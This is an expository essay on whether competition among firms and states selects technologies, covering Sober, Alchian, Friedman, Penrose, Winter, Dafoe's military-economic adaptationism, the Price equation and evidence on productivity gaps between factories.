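# Natural selection among organisations and the direction of technology

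## What the claim says and what it competes with

Natural selection among organisations occurs when firms, armies and states with certain practices survive or grow more than others, so that those practices become more common. Some economists, political scientists and AI researchers hold that this process strongly influences which technologies spread, whatever the people involved intend. The idea belongs to an older dispute about technological determinism, a loose name for the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. The best-known line in that dispute is Karl Marx's "the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord", after which he paired the steam-mill with the industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, dates the modern debate from that remark and credits an article by Robert Heilbroner with renewing it among historians of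 technology.

The claim about selection has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, competition limits what organisations can do. A steelmaker that pays twice the going price for ore will probably not last, but there may be a dozen viable ways to run a steelworks, and the owners can choose among them. This room for choice is usually called slack, meaning how far an organisation can depart from the most competitive practice and still survive. In the strong form, competition determines the path of technology, so that much the same machines would eventually appear in much the same order even if the inventors, owners and ministers were different people.

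People often treat evidence for the weak form as if it supported the strong one. A bankruptcy shows that one option was closed, but several others may still have been open.

### How a population changes while its members do not

The philosopher Elliott Sober, in *The Nature of Selection* (1984), imagined a classroom that admits only children who can read at a given level. The admission test explains why all the children in the room read that well. It doesn't explain why one particular child, Sam, reads that well, since he could read before he took the test. He can read because his parents and teachers taught him. Hermida and Okasha (2025), in *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, retell the example with a music exam and use it to separate two sorts of explanation. Years of music lessons would be a transformational explanation, which is about how each child changed. The exam is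 a variational explanation, because it accounts for why the class contains these children and not others. According to *Population Thinking and the Uniqueness of Biological Entities* (2025), every theory of change before Darwin was transformational.

Among organisations, selection is change in a population because organisations with some traits survive or grow more than others. Adaptation is change inside a surviving organisation through learning, imitation or deliberate choice. The selection environment is everything that determines which organisations survive or grow, including customers, investors, enemies and laws.

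Selection can remake an industry through a modest growth advantage, even if no firm ever changes its method. Suppose firms using a new method make a tenth of an industry's output and grow by 10 per cent a year while the rest stand still. The method will account for half the output after about 23 years and nine-tenths after about 46. Since this takes about a working lifetime, a technology that takes over an industry in five years has almost certainly spread by adaptation as well.

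*Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter on the philosophy of biology, quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin's version of what selection requires. He lists variation, heredity and differential fitness: individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Firms and states do not have offspring in any strict sense, but Hermida and Okasha accept that selection can work through survival alone, without reproduction or even direct competition, provided there is a population whose members differ. Organisations meet that requirement when their habits persist from year to year in manuals, machinery and the training of recruits.

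Hermida and Okasha insist that selection requires a population. They object to the hypothesis that life on Earth as a whole evolved the means to keep the planet habitable, because there is only one such whole and so nothing was selected from among alternatives. The same objection applies to any loose statement that "civilisation" has been selected for better technology. Selection can act on states within a civilisation, but it cannot act on the history of human technology as a whole, because there is only one.

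Philosophers still disagree about whether selection ever explains the traits of an individual. Witteveen (2019), in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*, sides with Sober, who holds that it does not. If Rose only goes out with blue-eyed men, her preference explains why all her partners have blue eyes, but not why Thom, one of those partners, has blue eyes, because he had them before they met. Birch (2012), in *The Negative View of Natural Selection*, had argued that this reasoning depends on a faulty test. Under the test, a cause helps explain why one thing happened rather than another only if the other would have happened without that cause. A traveller might be stuck in London because leaves block the line there and the drivers are on strike in Paris. Removing only one obstacle would not free the traveller, so by the test neither helps explain the delay.

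Birch's biological example is a dark moth with dark parents, living where pale moths die before they can breed. If its parents had been pale, this moth would never have existed, so the test would make the parents' genes irrelevant to its colour. That is absurd, and Birch concludes that the test should be rejected and that past selection can help explain an individual's traits. Witteveen answers that the critics misunderstand what a "why this rather than that?" question presupposes.

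If a firm was ruthless from its first day, competition can explain why it is still in business and why it is large, but not why its founders chose to make it ruthless. Birch's view is somewhat stronger where new firms copy old ones, because a start-up whose founders learned their methods at a surviving firm inherits practices that selection preserved.

### Motives, incentives and institutions

Three other explanations compete with selection, and a hypothetical case helps distinguish them. Suppose every haulage company on a busy route has its drivers drive eleven hours a day, and most people in the trade, including owners, say they dislike it.

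One explanation is motive, meaning what the people who run an organisation want for its own sake. On this account, the owners want money more than they want rested drivers, whatever they say. If people who care about the drivers took over, the drivers' hours should come down and stay down, with no change in prices or laws.

A competing explanation is incentives, the rewards and penalties that decision-makers foresee and respond to. Here the incentive might be a bonus that customers pay for next-day delivery. New owners would be offered the same bonus and would soon do as the old ones did. If the bonus were abolished, the old owners would shorten the hours within weeks, before any company had closed.

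Another possible explanation is institutions, meaning the rules, norms or laws that shape what competition rewards. Perhaps the law permits eleven hours of driving and makes the driver, not the company, liable for accidents. Replacing the owners under that law would achieve little, but if the legislature sets a limit of nine hours and enforces it, every company complies and they compete on fuel or routing instead.

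On the selection account, companies with shorter hours once existed, but they lost contracts and shrank. If one company now gets humane owners, it either loses business or drifts back to eleven hours, and the average for the trade hardly moves. Even if all the companies got humane owners on the same day, hours would gradually rise again, starting with the first company to lengthen them or with a new entrant. A change in the rewards or the law would alter the selection environment and eventually the practice, but unless managers saw the change coming, the practice would change only as fast as companies grew and failed.

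So replacing the leaders is a good test of motives. Replacing the rewards or the rules is a poor test of selection, because explanations based on incentives or institutions also predict a response. Selection works through the turnover of companies and doesn't require anybody to foresee the penalty, whereas incentives work by getting existing companies to change because they foresee it. The economist Armen Alchian argued that markets can select methods nobody chose. Institutions compete with selection less directly. They often set the conditions under which selection operates, in which case both explanations can be true and the question is which of them fixes the direction.

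Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who has stated the competitive account most fully, has also given some support to the motive account. In February 2025 Dafoe, then director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity with a podcast, that in crises and other pivotal moments a great deal depends on the ideas and character of a few individuals. He gave this as a reason for leaving a research centre he had founded and going to DeepMind to advise its leaders from inside. He also praised his employers' wisdom, which is weak evidence about them. His general point is compatible with the weak form of the claim, since leaders can matter a great deal wherever competition leaves several options open, but it is hard to reconcile with the strong form.

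### Military-economic adaptationism

Dafoe published his theory in *On Technological Determinism* (2015), an article in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*. It went against the prevailing view in his field. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, scholars such as Langdon Winner, Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul had written of technology almost as if it had a will of its own. A later generation, the social constructivists, studied in detail how particular inventions came about and found arguments, false starts and rival ideas of what a bicycle or an aeroplane should be. By the time Dafoe began his doctorate, "technological determinism" was mainly a term of abuse.

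He answered that both camps could be right at different scales. The history of a single invention is full of choices that could have gone otherwise, but over centuries and across continents there are large patterns that nobody seems to have chosen. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he mentioned the steady growth in transistor density, the rising speed of transport, and the return of Germany and Japan to their pre-war growth paths after 1945.

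These patterns are real, but they are not yet evidence for selection, because coordination and incentives could explain them without any organisation failing. Chipmakers shared an industry roadmap, so each knew what the others expected to achieve and when, and that alone could keep a trend straight. Economists can explain much of a post-war recovery by the high returns to rebuilding in a country that has lost its factories but kept its skills.

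The theory supplies a mechanism for such patterns. Constructivists often replied to determinists that technology only opens a door and people decide whether to walk through. Dafoe agreed that technology opens the door, but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through". His mechanism needs three conditions. Groups must differ in their response to a new technology, so that at least one adopts it while others ignore it. Using it must add to that group's wealth or fighting strength. And the groups must be in contact, so that one group's advantage puts pressure on the rest. The groups that held back then either adopt the technology or lose resources to those that already have it.

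The claim has three implications. First, over long periods, technology and social organisation should move towards whatever makes groups rich and strong, regardless of what people would have preferred. Second, this can leave most people worse off. Dafoe's example is farming, which spread even though it probably lowered the health and welfare of the typical person for most of the time between its invention and the Industrial Revolution. Third, the pressure should be weaker where there is less rivalry, so a sheltered country, as Tokugawa Japan was for about two centuries, has more freedom to refuse a useful technology than one with strong neighbours.

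Defeat and bankruptcy are rare compared with the amount of change the theory has to explain. Most states that bought modern rifles, for example, had not recently lost a war because they lacked them. Dafoe therefore also relies on anticipatory adaptation, in which an organisation changes now to avoid a future competitive loss. He calls this vicarious selection, a term he takes from the aviation historian Walter Vincenti, who used it for engineers testing a wing by calculation or in a wind tunnel to avoid discovering its faults in flight. Anticipatory adaptation lets the theory explain much more, but a serious weakness is that it depends on someone's judgement of what rivals will do. That judgement can be mistaken or a pretext, as when a general who already wants a new weapon claims that a rival is about to build it.

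The theory is a special case of a broader one that Dafoe calls sociotechnical selectionism, in which anything may do the selecting. Cyclists' tastes, a regulator's standards and a profession's fashions all count as selection environments, so the broader theory also covers the constructivists' cases. People can alter some environments more than others, and in Dafoe's view selection is most deterministic where nature rather than law sets the rules. The range of a gun depends on physics and chemistry, and no parliament can overturn the result of a battle by passing a law. Which firm wins a market depends partly on patents, liability, taxes and bankruptcy law, all of which people can change. By this reasoning, the strong form should find its best cases in war between states and its worst in regulated industries.

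Britain's electricity supply in the First World War is an example of the mechanism small enough to examine closely. The historian Thomas Hughes describes it in *Networks of Power* (1983), a comparative study of electrification. Before the war, London alone had about seventy generating stations and ten different frequencies. Engineers knew that larger, interconnected networks made cheaper power, and they had already built one on Tyneside. But borough councils and small companies protected their own works, using legal powers Parliament had given them. Then munitions factories needed far more electricity while coal and labour ran short, and the government pressed neighbouring undertakings to link their systems. Engineers had argued for decades against the political preference for local control, but it took the needs of the war to overcome it, within a few years.

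This was anticipatory adaptation rather than selection in the strict sense, because no state perished for having too many frequencies and Britain changed its practice to avoid losing. After the war the local interests recovered, and Parliament stripped the compulsory powers from the electricity reform of 1919, as the theory predicts when rivalry eases. Yet in 1926, in peacetime, another Act created a central board to build a national grid. Institutions explain this move to the efficient arrangement better than military competition does.

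Dafoe himself warned that explanations of this kind easily become stories that no evidence could refute. If a practice spreads, it is called fit; if it dies out, it is called unfit; and if a wasteful one survives, competition is said to have been weak. Constructivists also have a political worry, which people now raise about AI, that calling a technology inevitable keeps citizens from imagining alternatives and gives its builders an excuse. Dafoe replies that people who want to change things need to know where the system will resist, or they will waste their effort. That is a good reason to want a true account of the pressure, but it doesn't show that the pressure exists. A forecast that competition will favour AI over people, for instance, still needs evidence for its premises.

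### Four questions for any case

Selection among firms can explain why a practice is common only if firms' practices once varied. If all the firms in an industry did the same thing from the start, the explanation must lie in something they shared, such as their training, their suppliers or the law. It also matters whether any firm tried the alternatives, because a practice that was only proposed has not been selected against.

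The claim depends on whether the variation affected survival or growth. Organisations that last have many traits, most of which did not help them last. Hermida and Okasha give the example of the bird of paradise, whose courtship dance evolved because it attracts mates, even though it also attracts predators. Likewise, a successful company may owe its success to cheap capital and have a harsh style of management that does it no good. Survival may also be due to luck, especially where there are few competitors. If a coin weighted slightly towards heads lands heads on a single toss, nobody can tell whether the weighting or chance was responsible, and the survival of one firm out of three is not much more informative.

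The nearest thing to an experiment is to check whether conduct relaxed when rivalry eased. If competition was sustaining a practice, the practice should weaken after a truce, a monopoly or a closed border, whereas a practice that depends on what the leaders want should continue as before. Any change may take time to appear, because a practice can outlast its cause. American cities that spread out around the car, for example, are now hard to serve with other transport, whatever pressures first produced them. Managers who expect the rivalry to resume may also not change their behaviour.

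Sometimes nobody set the rules of competition, and survival depended on the properties of gunpowder or the reach of an enemy's fleet. More often a government set them by deciding what firms could own, sell or be sued for, or determined what sold by being the largest customer. In those cases selection may still explain why some firms survived and others died, but the direction the survivors took goes back to a decision that somebody could have made differently.

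## Alchian's argument that markets select methods nobody chose

In 1946 two economists, Richard Lester and Fritz Machlup, disagreed in print about how businessmen make decisions. Textbooks assumed that a firm keeps hiring until one more worker would cost more than that worker brings in. Lester argued that businessmen make no such calculation, so the theory must be wrong, and Machlup replied that in effect they do. Armen Alchian, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought both positions irrelevant. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), he argued that a market can fill up with efficient firms even if nobody in them knows what makes them efficient.

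Alchian had seen the limits of calculation at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force. *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008) describes Alchian's work there on the cost of building aircraft. Planners used a standard formula to predict the labour needed for a production run, and Alchian estimated its average error at 25 per cent for a run of 1,000 aircraft. With errors that large, a manufacturer had no sound basis for choosing between two methods whose costs differed by 10 per cent.

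### Profit as a test rather than a goal

Economists usually assume that firms maximise profit. Alchian, drawing on the economist Gerhard Tintner, objected that nobody can follow this as an instruction when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a bakery can keep its old oven, which will earn either £80,000 or £100,000, or buy a new one, which is equally likely to earn £300,000 or lose £80,000. The new oven has the higher average, but it may ruin the bakery. Until the year is over, neither oven can be called the one that maximises profit. The owner can only decide which spread of outcomes to accept, and that depends on their taste for risk. Alchian thought that telling the firm to maximise its average or "expected" profit evaded the problem, because an average ignores the spread.

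Market selection, however, doesn't depend on firms having the right goal. Firms that make a profit survive and those that keep making losses disappear, whatever reasoning or accident produced the result. Alchian stressed that survival requires positive profit, not maximum profit. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. He compared this to a race, in which the fastest wins "even if all the competitors loaf".

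Alchian's test allows some slack, but how much depends on a firm's rivals. If every mill in a district wastes a tenth of its cotton, the waste drives none of them out of the market. If one mill then stops wasting cotton and cuts its prices, the others have less slack, even though they have changed nothing. This supports the weak form of the claim about competition, but not the strong one.

### Travellers without a map

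To see how much selection could do alone, Alchian first imagined firms with no foresight. He compared them to thousands of travellers leaving Chicago by car, each choosing a road at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might call their drivers wise or efficient. If somebody then moves the petrol to another road, some of the drivers stranded along it can set off again, so the traffic seems to have changed direction although no driver has changed route.

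Alchian thought economists could often predict how an industry will change by knowing which conditions allow firms to survive. In his example, wages rise and every businessman surveyed says he has not adjusted his workforce. But the firms that already used more machinery per worker now have lower costs than their rivals, so more of them survive, and the average surviving firm is more mechanised than the average firm was before. This can happen even if every survey answer is true, so interviews with managers would be a poor way to detect selection.

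The example works only if somebody happens to take the right road. Alchian said that how common a method becomes depends on the probability that some firm tries it and the probability that it survives once tried. A method that no firm tries cannot spread, however profitable it would have been. He also left open who decides where the petrol goes. In a real industry, a government may decide this.

### How long survival can be luck

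Alchian used a model from the French mathematician Émile Borel to argue that chance could account for companies that prosper for generations. Two million Parisians form pairs and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if the players left the game to their heirs, a dozen or so would still be playing after a thousand years.

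The chance that a pair is still playing after n tosses is roughly √(2/πn), so a game a hundred times as long leaves a tenth as many pairs. Ten years comes to about 105 million tosses, which leaves 78 pairs out of a million, and a thousand years leaves about 8. Alchian's figures were a little too high, but his point stands. Half of all pairs stop at the second toss, yet a pair that has lasted ten years has a 95 per cent chance of lasting an eleventh. The long-lasting pairs are no more skilful than the new ones, and for the same reason the lower failure rate of old firms is weak evidence of good management.

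Alchian concluded that we can't tell from a business's age whether it survived by luck unless we know how many businesses started, and how often and how heavily each of them gambled. Some of his admirers have been less careful. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) suggest that apparent defects of profitable firms, such as conservatism and excessive bureaucracy, may help them, and that "their very persistence argues strongly for that conclusion". Persistence supports that conclusion only if a good number of less bureaucratic firms were tried and did worse.

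Alchian expected that the more uncertain the world was, the more profits would go to the venturesome and lucky instead of the logical and careful. Luck matters most where the stakes are high. If a thousand firms each staked everything once a year on a venture with a 60 per cent chance of doubling the firm and a 40 per cent chance of destroying it, about six would remain after ten years, each roughly a thousand times its original size. A cautious firm that grew by 5 per cent a year would be only 1.6 times its original size. Anyone who studied only the surviving risk-takers would conclude that bold firms do better, even though more than 99 per cent of the firms that took the gamble had failed.

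### Imitation and trial and error

Alchian didn't believe that real firms were this blind, and he then put foresight back into the model. He argued that managers facing uncertainty copy whatever successful firms appear to have in common, such as a conventional mark-up, accepted accounting ratios or a "proper" advertising policy. These rules, which look like mere custom, began as imitations of success. They also protect managers, who can expect less blame if they fail using the usual methods than if they fail using new ones. Because copying is imperfect, some imitators innovate by accident, and other firms may then copy their innovations.

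Managers also learn by trial and error, but Alchian doubted that this would lead a firm to the best method. He compared the firm to a short-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but might have to go down first to reach the top of the mound. If prices and rivals change between one trial and the next, the firm also cannot tell whether its new method or the new conditions produced the result. He thought success in a market came from many firms trying many things rather than from one firm searching well.

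Imitation and trial and error are forms of adaptation, since the surviving firms change. Alchian's full argument therefore combines adaptation with selection, as he acknowledged when he gave imitation, innovation and positive profits as the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection. The imitating firms he describes mostly react to successes they have already seen. He said much less about anticipatory adaptation, where a firm acts on a loss it expects.

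### Friedman's stronger version

Milton Friedman, who had refereed Alchian's paper for the *Journal of Political Economy*, used the idea in 1953 to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. "Let the apparent immediate determinant of business behavior be anything at all", he wrote, including habit or random chance. A business will prosper and expand if its behaviour happens to match that of a rational, informed maximiser; otherwise it will tend to lose resources and can last only if outsiders keep supplying them. Friedman concluded that economists may treat firms as if they maximised profit, even if no firm tries to.

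*Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, an introduction to a set of papers on how firms evolve, presents Friedman's version of the argument as extreme and Alchian's as much milder. Alchian said that the better of the existing firms would survive, whereas Friedman needed the survivors to be close to the best possible. Levallois reads Alchian as closer to Friedman, and as expecting industries to end up made up of maximising firms. Some of Alchian's passages support this reading, but he also warned that an economist who expects firms to converge on the optimum "may be pushing his luck too far", because success comes from the actions firms have actually tried and not from a set of perfect ones.

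The economist Tjalling Koopmans objected to Friedman that if natural selection is the reason for believing that firms maximise, economists should assume natural selection and work out what follows, which may or may not be maximisation. Few did this. Winter (1987), in *Competition and Selection*, described the selection argument as an informal "crutch" for theories that economists had built on other grounds.

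### Penrose on motives and inevitability

Edith Penrose, later known for her theory of how firms grow, attacked the whole approach in the *American Economic Review* in 1952. She mainly objected that biological analogies leave out intention. People run firms on purpose, and their search for profit is one of the main things a theory of the firm has to explain. She thought that treating an innovation as a chance mutation left it unexplained.

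Penrose also objected to biological analogies on political grounds. Levallois argues in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?* that later readers have largely ignored this objection. Penrose wrote that the analogies surround the growth of firms with an aura of "naturalness" and even inevitability, and so draw attention away from ethics and public policy. In a footnote she cited John D. Rockefeller, who compared a large business to a prize rose that a grower can produce only by sacrificing the buds around it, and called this the working out of a law of nature and of God.

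Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on the biology. He had added the comparison because readers of an early draft, which contained no biology, urged him to include it to make the theory easier to understand. This is a fair answer to the complaint about analogies, because the travellers and the coin tossers involve no organisms, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about intention. Alchian's argument takes a supply of different methods as given, and in a real industry people design those methods with some purpose in mind. If every engineer in a country had trained at the same school and shared the same ambitions, the market could select only among the machines those engineers wanted to build.

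Penrose accepted that firms faced competitive pressure, and her own theory made their growth depend on the businessman's search for profits. Late in life she praised the rise of evolutionary thinking in economics and told the economist Geoffrey Hodgson that she no longer took human deliberation for granted.

### When selection favours maximisers

Eleven years after Friedman's essay, Sidney Winter (1964) asked in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* what would have to be true for Friedman's conclusion to follow. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, still found Winter's critique less well known than Friedman's argument. Since then, economists have worked out some of the conditions in detail.

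One condition is that profit must turn into growth. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) built a model in the spirit of Winter's work with Richard Nelson, in which firms cannot borrow and must buy materials out of their own earnings. They proved that a firm with consistently higher returns drives out a less profitable one if the two owners are equally patient. The result can fail if they are not. Suppose one firm earns 10 per cent a year and its owner then withdraws 10 per cent of its value, while another earns 5 per cent and its owner withdraws 4 per cent. The more profitable firm shrinks by 1 per cent a year, while the less profitable one grows by nearly 1 per cent.

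Selection also requires the same methods to stay profitable. Nelson and Winter pointed out that the ranking of decision rules may change with the state of the market. A firm that never borrows may do best in slumps and worst in booms, and if slumps and booms alternate quickly enough, neither it nor rivals that borrow will disappear. Firms' growth can also change the ranking, because it changes output and therefore prices. Blume and Easley give examples in which only maximisers are left but the market never settles down, and in one of them the economy produces less than it could with the same resources.

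Outside investment further weakens Friedman's argument. If investors all judge firms correctly, they never finance the inefficient ones, so there is nothing for selection to remove. If they disagree, selection has to work on the investors first, and in some of Blume and Easley's examples the mistaken investors grow wealthier and keep inefficient firms alive. Friedman had allowed that outside resources could keep such a firm going, but he gave no reason to think those resources would run out.

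The argument also assumes that no firm is big enough to hurt another. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that where firms have market power, one that gives up some profit may outlast rivals that don't, if this harms them more than itself. Suppose two firms each earn £10 million, and one floods the market, cutting its own profit to £8 million and its rival's to £5 million. It has not maximised its profit, but it can now invest more than its rival. In an industry with a few large firms, selection may therefore favour aggression over efficiency.

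Finally, results must reflect ability closely enough for selection to act on it. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* describes a model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens in which a firm's performance is partly skill and partly luck. When luck carries over between periods and is occasionally extreme, the best results over time come mostly from luck, and selection can work against the most skilled firms.

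### Why practices must persist

Friedman's phrase "random chance, or whatnot" raises a further problem, because selection cannot keep increasing a better method's share of output if firms keep choosing their methods at random. Suppose half of an industry's output comes from firms using a better method, and those firms grow by 10 per cent in a year while the others stand still. The better method now accounts for about 52 per cent of output. If every firm then picks its method afresh by tossing a coin, the share falls back to about half, even though the lucky firms are still larger, and another year of selection starts from the same place.

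Alchian's argument lacks heredity, one of Lewontin's three requirements for selection. In an industry, heredity means that a firm's behaviour this year is a good guide to its behaviour next year. Alchian never made clear what would make a firm's behaviour persist. Levallois reports that Penrose, Winter and Hodgson all judged this a serious weakness.

Nelson and Winter gave an answer in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), which names Alchian as a forerunner. They proposed that firms run on routines, or regular ways of setting prices, maintaining machines, training recruits or deciding what to research. AcaWiki's summary of the book, *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, describes routines as the genes of firms, though routines, unlike genes, can be changed on purpose. In the most elaborate of Nelson and Winter's models, profitable firms add to their capital, while unprofitable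 ones shrink but also look for better methods. The founding work of modern evolutionary economics therefore combines selection with adaptation.

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman gave a reason why routines might be hard to change. Customers and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. To do both, an organisation needs fixed procedures and settled lines of authority, which make it slow to reorganise. Hannan and Freeman called this resistance to change structural inertia. On their account, selection itself helps to produce inertia, so inertia is not just a failing that selection has yet to remove.

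Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004), in *The evolution of inertia*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. In a population that no new organisations enter, the typical level of inertia rises over time, and the selection pressure towards inertia is stronger where organisations are more intricate and harder to see into. The theorem follows from the paper's assumptions and doesn't measure how inert real firms are. But it brings out a tension in Alchian's argument. Selection has to account for more of an industry's change when firms are more rigid, and for less when they copy one another more easily.

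### Separating selection from change inside firms

The geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that divides any change in a population's average into these two parts. Applied to an industry, it says that the change in the average level of a practice equals the part due to shifts in market share plus the part due to firms changing what they do. In symbols:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

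Here z is how far a firm has adopted the practice, z̄ is the industry average weighted by market share, and Δ is the change between two dates. The ratio w is a firm's later market share divided by its earlier share, so a firm that closes has a w of zero. Cov is the covariance and E is the average, both weighted by firms' earlier shares. The covariance is positive when firms that use the practice more also tend to gain share. New entrants have no earlier share, so the equation needs an extra term to include them.

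Suppose three firms make up an industry and automate different proportions of their work.

| Firm | Share before | Share after | Automation before | Automation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The average has risen by 0.11. The part due to selection is the rise that would have occurred if market shares had changed but each firm's automation had stayed at its old level. A tenth of the market passed from firm A, at 0.2, to firm C, at 0.6, which raises the average by 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.04. The other 0.07 comes from change inside the firms. Firms A and B each raised their automation by 0.1. Firm A, with 0.4 of the market at the end, adds 0.04, and firm B, with 0.3, adds 0.03.

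The split depends partly on the convention for weighting the changes inside firms. If we use the earlier market shares instead, these changes total 0.08, and there is a third term of −0.01 because firm A was shrinking while it automated.

The equation only breaks the rise into parts, so it does not show that competition caused 0.04 of it or that managers' choices caused 0.07. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, uses a version of it for organisations precisely because it rests on covariances alone and requires no assumptions about causes. Firm C may have gained customers because it had a better location and just happened to be automated too, in which case the 0.04 is no evidence that automation gave the firm an advantage.

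The 0.07 is just as ambiguous. Firm A's managers may have automated because they saw firm C taking their customers and feared losing more. Firm B lost no share, but its managers may have expected to. Or the price of machines may have fallen, the government may have offered a tax break, or the people in charge may have liked machines. All of these would produce the same numbers. In Harré's version of the equation, the second term is itself a form of selection among the members of each group, so a rise inside firm A might mean only that its automated departments had grown at the expense of the others.

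Successful adaptation can hide the pressure that caused it. Suppose firms A and B had refused to automate any further, and firm A's share had fallen to 0.2 while firm C's rose to 0.5. The average would have reached 0.46, almost the same as when they did automate, but selection would have accounted for all of the increase. A small selection term may therefore mean that competition was weak, or that it was so strong that firms adapted before they lost share. To tell which, one has to know what the managers of firms A and B expected to happen if they did nothing, and whether similar firms with no dangerous rival automated just as quickly.

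## How strongly markets remove inefficient factories

Alchian and Friedman reasoned about firms in general. Economists now have records of what individual factories buy, employ and sell, so they can check how thoroughly competition removes the inefficient ones. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010), a survey of this research, reports that in the average American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. These industries are narrowly defined, and *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson, 2012) gives the makers of saw blades as an example.

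The measure is total factor productivity, which is output divided by a weighted combination of labour, equipment and materials. Some of the measured gap between plants reflects inputs missing from the records rather than inefficiency. For example, if one plant has more skilled workers than another but the data give only the number of employees, that plant appears to use a better method.

Syverson (2003) points out in *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion* that if nothing got in the way of selection, plants with low costs could undercut the rest and take their customers until every plant still open was as productive as the best. But a productivity gap between plants at one moment doesn't prove that selection is weak. An industry might constantly attract unproductive newcomers that fail within months, and a census would still count some of them before they closed.

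Differences in productivity between factories persist for some time. Syverson's survey reports that a plant typically keeps 60 to 80 per cent of its lead or lag from one year to the next. At those rates, half of a lead disappears in one to three years, whereas a method may need decades to spread through an industry by the growth of its users alone. Most leads would therefore disappear before selection had much effect. Real leads probably last somewhat longer than these figures suggest, because errors in the data make a plant's measured productivity fluctuate from year to year.

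More productive plants are also more likely to survive, in almost every country, period and industry that economists have studied. But several things can protect a high-cost plant from this selection. One is the cost of transport. Ice is much the same wherever it is made, but it is expensive to move, so a plant that makes it for £60 a tonne can keep its local customers against a distant rival that makes it for £50, as long as delivery from the rival costs more than £10 a tonne. Brands have a similar effect, since some shoppers pay more for a well-known bleach than for a chemically identical one. Other plants survive because they make specialised products or have dealt with the same customers for years.

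### Wider gaps in China and India

Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, compared Chinese and Indian factories with American ones. They used revenue productivity, which is based on the money a plant's output brings in rather than the quantity it makes. In their model, revenue productivity should be equal across an industry even if some plants are technically better than others. A plant has a reason to expand if an extra machine and operator would bring in more money there than at other plants, and as it sells more, its price falls until the advantage is gone. High revenue productivity therefore suggests that something, such as a lack of credit, has kept a plant too small, while low revenue productivity suggests that something, such as a subsidy, has kept it too large.

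Hsieh and Klenow found that the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles of plant productivity was 3.3 in the United States in 1997, 4.9 in China in 2005 and 5.0 in India in 1994. (Their American figure isn't comparable with Syverson's 1.92, because they measured output by value added, which leaves out the cost of materials.) They calculated that if capital and labour moved between plants until the differences were no larger than in the United States, manufacturing productivity would rise by 30 to 50 per cent in China and 40 to 60 per cent in India, even if no plant improved its methods.

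India also had many more very inefficient plants than the United States, which Hsieh and Klenow thought consistent with policies that help such plants survive. Klenow (2022) lists as a general finding that revenue productivity rises steeply with physical productivity, especially in developing economies. By Hsieh and Klenow's reasoning, the most efficient plants are therefore the furthest below the size they should be.

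Some of the difference between countries may come from how statisticians process the data. The US Census Bureau edits the returns it receives and fills in missing answers. Rotemberg and White (2021), in *Plant-to-Table(s and Figures)*, compared the edited data with the plants' original responses and found far more variation in the originals. By the usual measure, American manufacturing allocated its resources about five times as efficiently in the edited data for 2002 and 2007 as in the raw data, and about fifty times as efficiently in 2012. Editing also removes real mistakes, so the raw figures are not necessarily better. Hsieh and Klenow used earlier censuses, and it is hard to say how much of their gap would remain if all three countries treated their data alike.

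### Why an efficient plant can fail

Most studies measure a plant's output in money because they lack data on quantities. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, had both quantities and prices for individual American plants. They chose about a dozen industries whose products hardly differ between plants, including block ice, white bread and oak flooring. They could therefore calculate physical productivity, such as the number of loaves a bakery gets from given inputs, separately from revenue productivity, which also depends on the price of a loaf. Even in these industries, the plant at the 90th percentile was about twice as productive as the plant at the 10th.

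The two measures can rank plants differently. Two bakeries might each spend £125 a day on the same inputs. The first bakes 120 loaves and sells them for £1 each in a town with several bakers. The second bakes only 100, but it is the only bakery in its town and charges £1.30. The first bakery is more efficient, but it loses £5 a day and will close if nothing changes, while the second makes a profit of £5 a day.

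Foster and colleagues found that prices did differ in this way. Plants with high physical productivity tended to charge less, while plants with high revenue productivity tended to charge more. Earlier studies linked survival to revenue productivity, which mixed the effects of efficiency with those of demand for the plant's product. The two effects partly hid each other, so the studies understated both. Markets select on profitability, and a plant can be profitable because it is efficient or because its customers will pay more.

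This finding makes selection look stronger, since efficiency protects a plant more than the older studies suggested. But it also undermines Friedman's inference from survival to efficiency, because loyal customers can keep a poor production method in use.

### Whether better firms grow faster

Competition could also favour efficient firms by moving customers and workers towards them, without closing any others. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, looked for this effect among 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States between 2000 and 2007. They divided each industry's change in output per worker into a part due to changes inside firms and a part due to shifts in employment between firms, much as the Price equation does.

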